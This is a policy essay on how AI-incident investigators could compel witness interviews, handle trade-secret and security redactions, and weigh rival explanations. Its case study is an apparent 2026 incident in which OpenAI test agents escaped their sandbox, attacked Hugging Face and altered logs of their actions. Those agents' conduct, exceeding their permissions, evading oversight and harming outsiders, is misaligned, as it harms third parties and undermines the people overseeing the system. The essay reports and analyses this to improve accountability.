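The Government of Canada's *Canadian Transportation Accident Investigation and Safety Board Act* (1989) combines compulsion with protection. An investigator who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone holds relevant information can order them to hand it over or give a statement, under oath if necessary. Refusing or knowingly giving false information can bring up to two years in prison. The investigator can also ask a court to punish a refusal as contempt.

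In return, the statement is privileged, so nobody may pass it on without the witness's written permission unless the Act allows it. The privilege also covers the witness's identity and any summary of the statement. Nobody may use the statement against the witness in "any legal or other proceedings", except prosecutions for perjury, contradictory evidence or offences under the Act. This section does not mention disciplinary proceedings by name, although several others in the Act do. A version for AI staff should add them, since an engineer may fear dismissal more than a lawsuit.

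The TSB may use a statement as it thinks necessary for safety. It must give the statement to a coroner who asks for it, and to military investigators in a joint case. Judging by the provision's heading, police also had access until Parliament repealed the relevant paragraph in 1998.

A judge can override the privilege by reading the statement in private and may order its release if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The TSB's policy is to oppose every request from litigants for statements and, if a court orders release, to ask for a confidentiality order (TSB, 2018). It quotes witnesses in its reports only when it can't support an essential finding any other way.

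Courts do not always side with the TSB. Passengers who sued over an Air Canada crash at Halifax in 2015 sought the cockpit voice recording, which has a similar privilege. A judge listened to it in private, found it necessary to resolve the dispute and ordered its release. The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two in 2022, according to Canadian Lawyer's *In ruling on disclosure of airplane cockpit voice recordings*. The Act's test for releasing recordings is almost identical in wording to its test for releasing statements, so a Canadian investigator cannot promise a witness complete secrecy.

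The passengers had a fair claim, and a company attacked by an AI agent could make the same one. If an engineer tells an investigator that a manager ignored her warning, the victim needs that evidence to prove negligence, and secrecy would protect the manager as well as the engineer. But the case for secrecy is stronger for interviews than for recordings. A cockpit recorder runs whether or not the pilots trust the investigator, while the engineer may say nothing useful if she expects her words to be used in a lawsuit. The victim can also question her directly in its own case.

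The NTSB gives more weight to openness. When it revised its rules in 2017, Boeing and others objected to its plan to publish interview transcripts because the international standard for air accidents generally forbids this. The NTSB kept its discretion to publish any part of a transcript, including the witness's name, and formally registered its departure from the standard. For AI incidents, Canada's approach seems better because outsiders can often check an investigator's conclusions against the AI model's transcripts and network logs without exposing a witness.

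### Boeing and the missing names

Investigators can make little use of a power to question witnesses if they don't know who the witnesses are. On 5 January 2024, minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of the Boeing 737 MAX 9. The NTSB found that the bolts meant to hold the plug had been missing, and it wanted to interview the factory workers who had removed and refitted the plug.

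On 6 March, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not identified the door team or given investigators access to it. Some requested records were also missing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Boeing*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, gave the company 48 hours to supply the names.

According to Global News, Boeing said it had named some employees soon after the accident, including door specialists it thought would have relevant information. It supplied the full list after Homendy's testimony. Boeing also said there was no documentation to share if nobody had documented the removal.

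Both accounts could be true, since Boeing may have given the names it considered relevant while the NTSB waited for the ones it needed. But Boeing was an official party to the investigation, with a duty to withhold nothing relevant, and it still produced a staff list only after two months and a public hearing. A week later Homendy wrote to the committee that the NTSB did not yet know who had done the work. She worried that the attention to names would discourage front-line workers from talking, and had told her staff to protect the workers' identities.

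### When prosecutors are interested too

By then, the press had reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into the blowout. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets a person refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict them. Companies have no such right. An investigator could therefore obtain a lab's record of an alert even if the engineer who read the alert declined to explain what she did next.

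OpenAI's staff would have had reason to think about this from the start. The Decoder noted that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

US prosecutors can overcome a witness's refusal to answer by granting immunity. The witness must then answer, but prosecutors may not use the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against the witness. This restriction can undermine a later prosecution. In 1987 Congress compelled Oliver North, a former White House aide, to testify under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990, mainly because prosecutors had not shown that the trial witnesses were unaffected by his televised testimony.

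Canada keeps the safety and police investigations largely separate. Its federal police may investigate the same accident, and the TSB's needs do not take precedence over theirs, but the police have to gather their own evidence. An American law would need broader protection than the Canadian text, which bans only the use of the statement itself and does not mention evidence found through it. US courts would require a ban on using either one before a witness had to answer.

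### Reports that lawyers control

After an incident, a lab usually investigates itself first, often with outside experts working for its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the related work-product rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so an investigator who cannot make an engineer repeat what she told the company's lawyer can still ask her whether she saw the alert.

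A ruling against Capital One, a US bank, shows that hiring investigators through a law firm does not always keep their report from people who sue. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million of the bank's customers and applicants in 2019, its law firm engaged the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written a very similar report even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work before the breach, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

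The ruling gave lawyers a reason to control such reports more tightly. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told forensic firms to leave out recommendations or write no report, and limited the firms' direct contact with the victim's technical staff. A company could know less about its own weaknesses as a result, because a written explanation might help someone sue it. The three propose that the confidentiality of such investigations should not depend on whether lawyers are involved.

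OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm that advised the company on forensics, in two ways. The introduction presents it as an adviser that helped validate key findings and reduce future risk, while a later passage lists it among experts "retained to assist counsel". If CrowdStrike wrote a report and a victim sued to obtain it, the first description would help the victim argue for disclosure, and the second would help OpenAI argue for withholding it.

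The NTSB requires a company that joins its investigation to tell the lead investigator if it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, and to provide the findings with anything privileged marked. When General Electric asked the NTSB to confirm that companies need not disclose privileged reviews, the NTSB kept the general duty but said it usually had no use for privileged material. It also dropped a proposal to make companies seek approval before some reviews, after they warned that this could delay safety improvements. The rule covers only findings that exist, so if a lab's lawyers have told the forensic firm to write nothing down, investigators have to question the firm's staff.

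### Contracts and whistleblowers

Staff may stay silent because of agreements they have signed. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former staff from them. A private contract generally cannot excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, but it can easily deter people from coming forward when the investigator does not already know of them.

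California's SB 53 has protected some AI staff from retaliation since January 2026. Employees are covered only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The threshold of harm for a catastrophic risk is as high as the one in the state's reporting duty. An engineer on a different team who reported the June takeover of OpenAI's package service might meet neither condition, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that someone had broken the law.

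In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, with no minimum number of deaths, and no employment contract could waive that protection. The bill suits containment failures better, because they may be serious warnings even if no one was hurt.

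### An interview rule for AI labs

A workable rule would take most of its protections from Canada and add what the Boeing and Capital One cases show to be missing:

1. Within 48 hours of a full investigation opening, the lab names everyone who ran, monitored or approved the activity, including contractors, and corrects the list as it learns more.
2. The investigator can compel an interview in private. The witness may bring one person, who may not be another witness or represent the lab, and the lab pays for an independent lawyer if the witness wants one.
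3. Nobody may use the statement, or evidence found through it, against the witness in court or at work, except for lying or obstruction. A court may release it to a victim only if the victim cannot get the evidence elsewhere.
4. If a witness invokes the right against self-incrimination, the investigator first tries other witnesses and records, then consults prosecutors before compelling an answer.
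5. The lab hands over the factual findings of any internal inquiry, and its forensic advisers must answer factual questions even if they wrote no report. The lab may keep its lawyers' advice.
6. No contract may stop anyone from talking to the investigator, and the lab may not punish them for it.

The fifth point needs a further protection, because a company that shows privileged material to the government usually loses the privilege against everyone else. Congress has already solved this problem for banks, which can give privileged material to their regulators without losing that protection against others. If labs had the same rule, they would have much less reason to avoid putting findings in writing.

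Prosecutors would face the greatest difficulty. If a manager who had knowingly hidden a break-in gave a full account under compulsion, prosecutors would have to prove that none of their evidence came from it. Consulting prosecutors first reduces that risk but gives them a way to slow the safety investigation. Victims would lose a convenient source of evidence, and some would have to pay lawyers to ask the same questions again. Witnesses could still be identifiable to some extent. If only two people were on call on the night of the incident, their colleagues will recognise them in the report however carefully the investigator words it.

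## How could findings be published without exposing lab secrets?

An investigator who has read a lab's transcripts, tested its model and questioned its staff will know things that should stay private because they could help a rival copy the lab's work or help an attacker break in. The investigator will also know things that would only embarrass the lab, and the lab has an incentive to claim that these are secrets too. Four kinds of material need different rules.

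| Material | Example | Whom publication could harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How a lab rewards its models in training | The lab, if rivals copy it | Publish the finding without the details that readers can do without |
| Security details | A flaw that nobody has fixed | Anyone who uses the same software | Withhold until there is a fix, but tell the people who must fix it at once |
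| Personal data | Staff names, customers' text in logs | The people concerned | Remove unless the finding makes no sense without it |
| Embarrassing facts | A manager ignored an alert | The lab's reputation | Publish |

Embarrassing facts and security details often occur together. For example, it is embarrassing that a manager ignored an alert, while the level of activity that triggered the alert is a security detail. A lab that wants to hide an embarrassing fact can usually find a related security detail to justify withholding it.

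### What existing law protects

The US Chemical Safety Board keeps a company's record confidential if disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. The company must prove the harm, and the board decides. Congress also barred companies from claiming confidentiality for data on the chemical release itself, so a company cannot call the amount of gas that escaped a trade secret. An equivalent rule for AI would bar labs from ever claiming secrecy for what their agents did to outsiders.

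Under 49 U.S.C. 1114, anyone may obtain the NTSB's records on request, with exceptions. The board may share trade secrets with other agencies, with congressional committees and with courts that will keep them confidential. It may also release them to the public to protect health and safety, but it must first let the company comment unless the delay would be dangerous.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal investigator who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. Investigators face no similar penalty for withholding too much.

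The Freedom of Information Act covers records held by federal executive agencies, as the Congressional Research Service (2006) explains, so it would apply to a new federal investigator's files but not to METR's. Its exemptions are poorly suited to AI incidents. One covers confidential business information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that a company need not show that release would cause it substantial harm. It can be enough that the company normally keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. Almost all of a lab's internal information would meet that test. But the Act has no general exemption for unclassified security details, such as an unpatched flaw. An AI investigator's own statute should therefore use the CSB's stricter test for trade secrets and explicitly protect security details.

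### Cockpit recordings and chains of thought

Congress protects cockpit voice recordings more strictly than trade secrets. The NTSB may not release the audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or, if there is none, when it puts most of its factual reports in the docket. People suing over a crash can get more only if a judge examines the material in private and finds that they need it for a fair trial. Pilots have more reason to accept a microphone in the cockpit if they know the audio will not be broadcast.

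Like a cockpit recording, a chain of thought is made during the event, and most of it is irrelevant to the cause. An AI investigator could reasonably copy the NTSB's rule by publishing the relevant passages at a fixed point and withholding the rest, as long as the investigator, not the lab, decides what is relevant. The NTSB's rule protects pilots' privacy, but the lab's main interest is commercial, because a rival could train its own model on a large collection of another model's reasoning.

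A closer parallel may be the effect of publicity on future records. Pilots might speak less freely if the public could hear them, and later models might learn from published transcripts that investigators read their reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not look at it. A model trained on the published report might not make that assumption. This worry is speculative, but it is a reason to keep whole transcripts off the web. It is a weak reason to withhold the few passages that support a finding.

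Those passages should appear in the agent's own words, because agents write in a compressed shorthand that even specialists misread, and nobody can check a paraphrase without the original.

### How Bayer used a security label

On the night of 28 August 2008, a tank of pesticide waste exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) attributes the accident to departures from the written start-up procedure, including the bypassing of safety devices. One worker died at the scene and another died 41 days later. More than 40,000 residents stayed indoors for over three hours on officials' advice.

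A tank about 80 feet from the blast held almost seven tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The tank survived because the exploding vessel flew the other way. Bayer was the last company in the United States to store MIC in large amounts, so people were bound to ask after the accident whether it should.

The CSB planned to present its early findings at a public meeting on 19 March 2009. In February, Bayer's lawyers told the board that much of what Bayer had already handed over was "sensitive security information", a legal label for details that could help someone attack the transport system. The plant stands on a river, and the U.S. Code's *Port Security* (2010) defines a facility as any structure in, on, under or next to American waters. Bayer accepted that the board could read the documents but said the board could not discuss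 them in public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*, the board cancelled the meeting while it assessed the claim.

The board's staff did not believe Bayer. An internal email from the board's public affairs office, *proposed memo to you and John* (Gilmour, 2009), called the claim "essentially a ploy by Bayer to get us to back off". A CSB lawyer noted that Bayer wanted the label to cover photographs of the plant and even information already public. But the board could not ignore the label. Its chairman, John Bresland, told Congress that he and his investigators could lose their jobs if they disclosed information that turned out to deserve the label.

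Other emails released with Gilmour's show that on 29 January a Coast Guard officer told Bayer that details of its processes and stocks should count as security information. A Bayer manager thanked him and asked for a meeting with his headquarters, so that they could "possibly discourage" the CSB from seeking the information at all.

A House subcommittee took up the dispute on 21 April, after its staff had reviewed more than 200,000 pages. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009), the chairman quotes Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, as admitting that the company wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid pressure to store less MIC. Buckner also confirmed that an internal document from 13 January gave only one reason for secrecy, the fear that the CSB would recommend reducing or eliminating the stock. He maintained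 that the company also had real security concerns and that the Coast Guard had confirmed Bayer's reading of the law. The January email supports his claim about the Coast Guard.

Bayer had put the label on about 2,000 pages, including operators' training records and reports of near misses. In the congressional hearing record, Buckner says that the company's outside lawyers later judged that only 12% of the documents qualified. The Coast Guard could have overruled the company but had not reviewed any of them. It had reviewed the slides for the CSB's public meeting, and it asked the board to remove only the time of day at which Bayer moved MIC within the plant.

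The CSB had 37 employees, and Bresland said the dispute had "just about killed us". The same team had to pause its investigation of a fatal explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery. Chemical Facility Security News (2009) quotes his written warning that companies might in future use such claims to "delay our investigations for years".

This time the delay was short. The transcript of the Chemical Safety Board's *Bayer CropScience Explosion and Fire Public Meeting* (2009) is dated 23 April, five weeks after the meeting's original date. In August, Bayer said it would cut its MIC stocks by 80%, and in 2011 it gave up making the chemical at Institute.

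Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia proposed a ban on using the label to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem Secrecy Ruse*. Congress passed the measure that autumn as part of a Homeland Security spending act, as Safety News Alert's *Law requires companies to provide more safety information* reported.

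### Who should decide what is secret

Bayer could label a page secret without anyone checking, and the penalties encouraged it to label too much. The Coast Guard's witness told the subcommittee that a company could be penalised for failing to mark a real secret, but he knew of no penalty for marking something that wasn't secret.

A security agency would judge what to publish better than the company would, but still not well enough. In January, Coast Guard officers agreed with Bayer after hearing only its side. They also had little reason to know which facts about a chemical process the public needed. But Bresland said that the CSB's staff were not qualified to assess security, and they might well have published the time of the MIC transfers. The investigating body should therefore decide what to publish, after taking advice from a security agency that has heard both sides.

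The amount of material under review mattered as much as who reviewed it. Bresland told Congress that if his staff had to check a fifth of the six million documents from an earlier refinery case, they "might as well pack up and go home". But the CSB could hold its meeting before anyone settled the status of 2,000 pages, because the Coast Guard only had to read the slides. An AI investigator should likewise ask a lab to mark up the draft report, not the underlying documents.

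### What METR negotiated

OpenAI could remove anything from METR's text that was not already public, which gave it far more control than Bayer had over the CSB's text. METR and Redwood still had some leverage over how the report described the gaps, because the summary statement at the top assured readers that nothing else important was missing. They could not have given that assurance if OpenAI had removed a finding and refused to let them mention the gap.

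The report clearly marks paraphrased and missing text. Curly brackets enclose paraphrased reasoning, and angle brackets within them enclose any part whose meaning the researchers were unsure of. Square brackets show where text is missing, including part of an agent's name. One note reads in full: "OpenAI redacted some context about how this model was trained and used for IP."

A public body should copy these markings, but they do not help a reader judge whether a removal was justified. OpenAI usually gave "IP" (intellectual property) as its reason, which nobody outside the company could test. It gave the same reason for capping direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had a good case for keeping 1,300 full transcripts from its rivals, but it is much harder to see what they would have learned from the seventy or so short passages that the cap kept out. In September Casar complained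 that both published reports described the agents' instructions and scoring incentives without releasing them. These may have contained a real secret, but no one had the authority to decide whether they did.

### A procedure with deadlines

A public investigator could keep METR's clear markings and take the veto away from the lab:

1. Investigators see every record without redactions. The lab may not withhold anything from them as a trade secret or a security risk.
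2. The investigator sends the lab the draft report. Within ten working days, the lab marks the exact words it wants removed, names the kind of secret and explains the harm, and a senior employee signs the claims. The investigator may publish anything left unmarked.
3. The investigator rules within five working days, looking first for wording that keeps the finding and drops the secret.
4. The lab then has five working days to appeal to a judge, who reads the disputed words in private and rules within 20. Meanwhile the investigator publishes the rest.
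5. At each gap, the report states what kind of secret is missing, roughly how much text it took up, whether the finding depends on it and when the investigator will review the removal.

The whole process takes at most 40 working days. Courts do not always keep to such timetables, but a lab would gain little by stalling if only a few disputed words were being withheld. The Coast Guard suggested that the CSB make Bayer justify each of its claims in a log. The board was reluctant because this would have delayed its meeting further. A fixed deadline would largely solve that problem. Congress should also make it an offence to claim secrecy for something the lab knows is merely embarrassing, so that the penalties no longer encourage labs to mark too much as secret.

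Sometimes the public will need to know a trade secret, for example if a training method that several labs use makes agents hide their actions. The investigator should be able to publish it on the same terms as the NTSB, which can disclose trade secrets to protect health and safety after hearing from the company. Disclosure could be expensive, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the exception into law before any lab hands over its records.

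### Three sentences from a draft report

Suppose investigators confirm that agents from Northfield, the invented lab, edited an online archive, as alleged. Northfield objects to three sentences in the draft.

| Draft | Northfield's claim | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| "Northfield gave 20% of the model's reward for tasks solved jointly with other agents, which taught it to seek them out." | Trade secret | "Northfield rewarded the model for solving tasks jointly with other agents [share of reward removed: trade secret], which taught it to seek them out." |
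| "The agents got out through an unpatched flaw in the file server," followed by the steps they took. | Security | "The agents got out through an unpatched flaw in the file server [method removed: security; review in 90 days]." |
| "On 4 March an engineer warned her manager about the edits, and he let the test continue." | Security | Unchanged |

Removing the number from the sentence about training preserves the lesson, which other labs can use to check their own training. The number would matter more if a smaller reward had proved harmless. In that case, the investigator could publish a range, such as "between a tenth and a third", and Northfield could argue before the judge that even the range gave too much away.

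The investigator should send the full details of the flaw to the server's maker immediately, because other labs may use the same product. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company ninety days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the maker hasn't fixed the flaw when the review is due, the investigator can extend the removal but must report the extension.

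Northfield argues that the third sentence reveals how it monitors its agents. That would be a fair objection if the sentence gave the number of edits that triggers the alert, since an attacker could then stay below that number. But knowing that a manager ignored a warning doesn't help an attacker. The draft already omits both people's names, and the rest shouldn't be removed just because it embarrasses Northfield.

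### The risk of a government store of secrets

Labs could object that the investigator's files would become a target. Foreign spies would certainly be interested in an agency that held several labs' transcripts, training details and unpatched flaws, and the US government has failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An agency the size of the CSB would struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

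The labs are not perfectly secure either, as OpenAI's agents showed inside the company's own cloud systems. But a second copy of the records would add to that risk, so the investigator should hold as little as it can. Its staff could read most records inside the lab's building, on machines the staff control, and take away only the passages that support the report. If they took 300 passages of 200 tokens each, they would have 60,000 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the estimated 6.5 billion in the OpenAI transcripts. The lab would have to preserve the rest, and fingerprints stored elsewhere would reveal any changes.

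The unredacted report also needs protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The Coast Guard proposed that the CSB do something similar, with a restricted version for people in the chemical industry who needed it for safety, but the CSB did not want to write two reports. For AI incidents, a full version seems worth having because someone outside the lab should be able to check that the redactions were made honestly. But every recipient could leak it, so members of the relevant congressional committees should read it in a secure room and not receive copies.

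With these limits, the objection is fairly weak against an agency that reads archives on site, though it is strong against one that copies them whole. It does not justify letting labs decide what the public may read, because deleting a sentence from a published report does not protect the investigator's files.

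## How should investigators settle competing accounts, and what force should their findings have?

Investigators have to decide which explanation to believe before they can publish a cause. The attack on Hugging Face has at least three proposed explanations: OpenAI may have configured its test badly, training may have taught the agents to get round their limits, or staff may have missed or discounted warnings. All three could be partly true, so investigators can't simply choose one.

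### Testing one account against another

Investigators should first write down each account in a form that could turn out to be false. "The test was flawed" is too vague because every test has flaws. "These agents would have attacked nobody if all their tasks had been solvable" is much better, because it tells investigators which experiment to run. They then list what they would expect to find if the account were true, and what they would expect if it were false. Evidence helps only as far as those two expectations differ:

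strength of evidence = P(evidence if the account is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose investigators think an account is as likely to be true as false. They find a record that they would expect 80% of the time if the account were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The record is 8 times as likely if the account is true, so the odds become 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. If they would expect the record 80% of the time either way, it should not change their estimate, however damning it looks.

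Investigators can rarely estimate such numbers well, but asking the question stops them from counting the same evidence for whichever account they already prefer. For example, many agents wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. This is good evidence against the account that they misunderstood their instructions. But they might have written it whether impossible tasks or earlier training led them to attack, so it does little to separate those two accounts. For this reason, Richards Heuer, who developed a similar method for CIA analysts, advised them to concentrate on disproving explanations.

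Each conclusion also needs a confidence level. "High" should mean that independent kinds of evidence agree and investigators have looked for other explanations. "Medium" should mean that the evidence fits but comes mainly from one source, or that a good alternative explanation remains. "Low" should mean that the account is little more than plausible.

### Three accounts of the OpenAI attack

| Account | What it predicts | What the public evidence shows | What outsiders cannot check | Confidence |
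|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly configured test | Agents with impossible tasks cause most of the trouble | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had solved | Whether agents with solvable tasks would have attacked anyone | High that it contributed |
| Behaviour reinforced in training | Similar behaviour earns rewards and grows before the test | OpenAI reports both | Whether a copy trained without those rewards would have behaved better | Medium that it contributed |
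| Missed or discounted warnings | Staff had enough information to stop the tests before the attack | OpenAI describes signals in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | What staff understood, and who approved the restart | High that there were warnings, low on why staff let the tests go on |

Only 22% of the test's tasks were unsolved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. But having an unsolved task was not enough to make an agent join the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 had been spread evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, yet only about 1,200 agents joined the main board. Some of the others probably ran out of time, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they could work.

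OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. That would strongly support blaming the test. However, OpenAI does not say which model it used, and it had stopped all use of the main research model by 25 July, so the result may come from a different model.

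The evidence about training also comes from OpenAI, but it goes against the company's own interest. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and OpenAI's training rewarded it. Such behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

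These trends make it likely that training mattered, but they don't show that the agents would have behaved differently in July without those rewards. To find out, investigators would have to retrain a copy.

Wijk and colleagues found another clue in how agents treated one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. An agent trained to collaborate might do this, whereas one that merely wanted to pass a badly designed test would have little reason to. But this favours the training account only slightly, because some of these agents believed they could no longer pass and so had little to lose.

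The two accounts also overlap. On 8 May, during training, an agent got a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. After trying for a long time, the agent attempted to break into the package service to reach the internet. Faulty tasks may therefore have first taught agents to look for workarounds and then given them a reason to do so in July.

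Stopping the tests in response to the warnings would certainly have prevented this attack, because it grew out of runs that began on 7 July. But it might only have delayed a similar attack if OpenAI had later run the same agents in the same environment. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Investigators could check this by running the monitor on the original transcripts.

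### Flawed tests or misaligned models?

Much of the public argument is about whether the 2026 events show flawed tests or misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something their developers did not intend.

*Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) blames flaws in the evaluations, not rogue models. There is a good case for this view. OpenAI had removed or reduced safeguards that its customers' models have, given agents tasks they could not solve, and left them a route out. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and that sandboxes are notoriously insecure. Blaming the model can also be convenient for a company. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI and Hugging Face's joint announcement seemed to present the incident as the model's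 fault.

On the other side, *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. OpenAI agrees that its models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. A weak barrier explains how the agents could get out, but not why they then attacked another company. The agents had clear instructions, and many recognised that they were exceeding those instructions.

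The misalignment side is right about that choice. But the choice doesn't show that the agents wanted to cause harm in general, and some evidence suggests they didn't. When one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for private data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. The reviewers also found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people. According to Fortune (2026), experts thought the incident was far less serious than the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear.

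Investigators could say with high confidence that the models were misaligned in this test. They could say much less about how the same models would behave with ordinary safeguards, because the only evidence is OpenAI's preliminary experiments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Booth that the attack was a wake-up call about both the control of powerful models and security at the labs. The two sides mostly disagree about which problem to fix first, and OpenAI would be unwise to fix only one.

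### Why a single root cause can mislead

When an accident required several things to go wrong, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so any of them could be called "the root cause". People tend to choose one that somebody else was responsible for. OpenAI's report attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. None of these is a decision by a manager, although the report concedes that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

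The NTSB's format reduces this problem by naming a probable cause and then listing contributing factors. On the public evidence, a provisional finding for OpenAI might read:

> The probable cause was that OpenAI ran highly persistent agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that did not contain them. Contributing factors were tasks that no model had solved, training that had rewarded agents for getting round limits, and the decision not to stop the tests after the 27 June alert.

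The probable cause here is something OpenAI controlled, and the attack could not have happened without it. Training ranks only as a contributing factor because the evidence for its effect is weaker. If a retrained copy of the model behaved well in the same test, investigators should rank training higher. The parties can still dispute the ranking, as they did over American Airlines flight 587, so the report should explain it.

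### Safeguards for the losing side

Companies will often dispute findings that go against them, and occasionally they will be right. The NTSB's public docket includes each party's view of the cause. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015) also require a party to a hearing to send its proposals to the other parties, so a rival can answer a self-serving theory before the board votes.

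Boeing also wanted to see the NTSB's draft reports, as is the practice under international aviation rules. It argued that keeping drafts from the parties could make the reports worse. The NTSB declined to write sharing drafts into its rules.

An AI investigator would have to show the lab its draft so that the lab could mark trade secrets. This would also give the lab a chance to argue about causes, so in fairness victims should see the draft too, with the disputed secrets removed. The investigator should also publish everyone's comments, apart from any secrets, along with its replies. Readers of METR and Redwood's report can't tell which passages changed because of OpenAI's comments.

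The investigating body should also publish its internal disagreements. NTSB members can attach written dissents to a report, so readers can see where the evidence allowed another conclusion.

After publication, a party or anyone else with a direct interest can ask the NTSB to reconsider its findings. The petition must offer new evidence or show that a finding is wrong, and the board will not consider arguments it has already heard. Other parties have 90 days to comment. The board never officially closes a case, so it can still consider important evidence years later.

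Petitions asking the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to reconsider its findings rarely succeed, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), but one did in March 2024. JD Supra's *NTSB Petitions for Reconsideration* reports that the board changed its findings and the probable cause for the November 2018 crash of a business jet in Indiana. The board had blamed a device on the wings. After the device's maker petitioned, the board concluded that it could not determine from the evidence why the plane had started to roll. The correction came more than five years after the crash, but it shows that a board can withdraw an explanation without having a better one.

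In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), a federal appeals court held that it could not review the board's reports or its denial of a petition to reconsider them, because neither was a final order. This keeps companies from using lawsuits to delay findings, but it leaves the board to judge its own mistakes. An AI investigator should therefore give each petition to people who did not work on the original report.

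### What courts may use

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in suits for damages, and the CSB's conclusions have similar protection. Regulators can still act on either agency's findings.

eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the NTSB board's report, which contains the probable cause and is barred as evidence, from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A lawyer cannot easily avoid the bar by hiring an expert to repeat the board's conclusions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

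The NTSB also limits its employees' testimony. The reasons given in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) include protecting the board's impartiality and keeping litigants from obtaining its staff's opinions. If a finding could decide a lawsuit worth billions, companies would treat every interview and draft as part of that lawsuit.

The cost falls on victims, who may have to pay experts to prove again what a public body has already established. A large company like Hugging Face could afford this more easily than the owner of a small online archive. An investigator of AI incidents could help by publishing a separate factual report and certifying that the logs in it are authentic. The report should list which agents entered which systems, and when. Any conclusion that the agents did it to fool a scorer would be an inference from their reasoning, so it belongs in the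 analysis that courts may not use.

### Recommendations, replies and orders to stop

Investigators can quickly issue a recommendation that has no legal force, even before they could prove a violation, but a company can ignore it. Requiring the company to reply publicly makes the recommendation harder to ignore while leaving the decision with the company. Congress currently requires such replies only from certain officials.

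Labs should have to reply to each recommendation within 30 days, saying what they will do and by when, or why they refuse. Someone other than the lab should check that it has kept its promises. The Jackson explosions show the risk of relying on a company's own account, as the NTSB had done with Atmos Energy.

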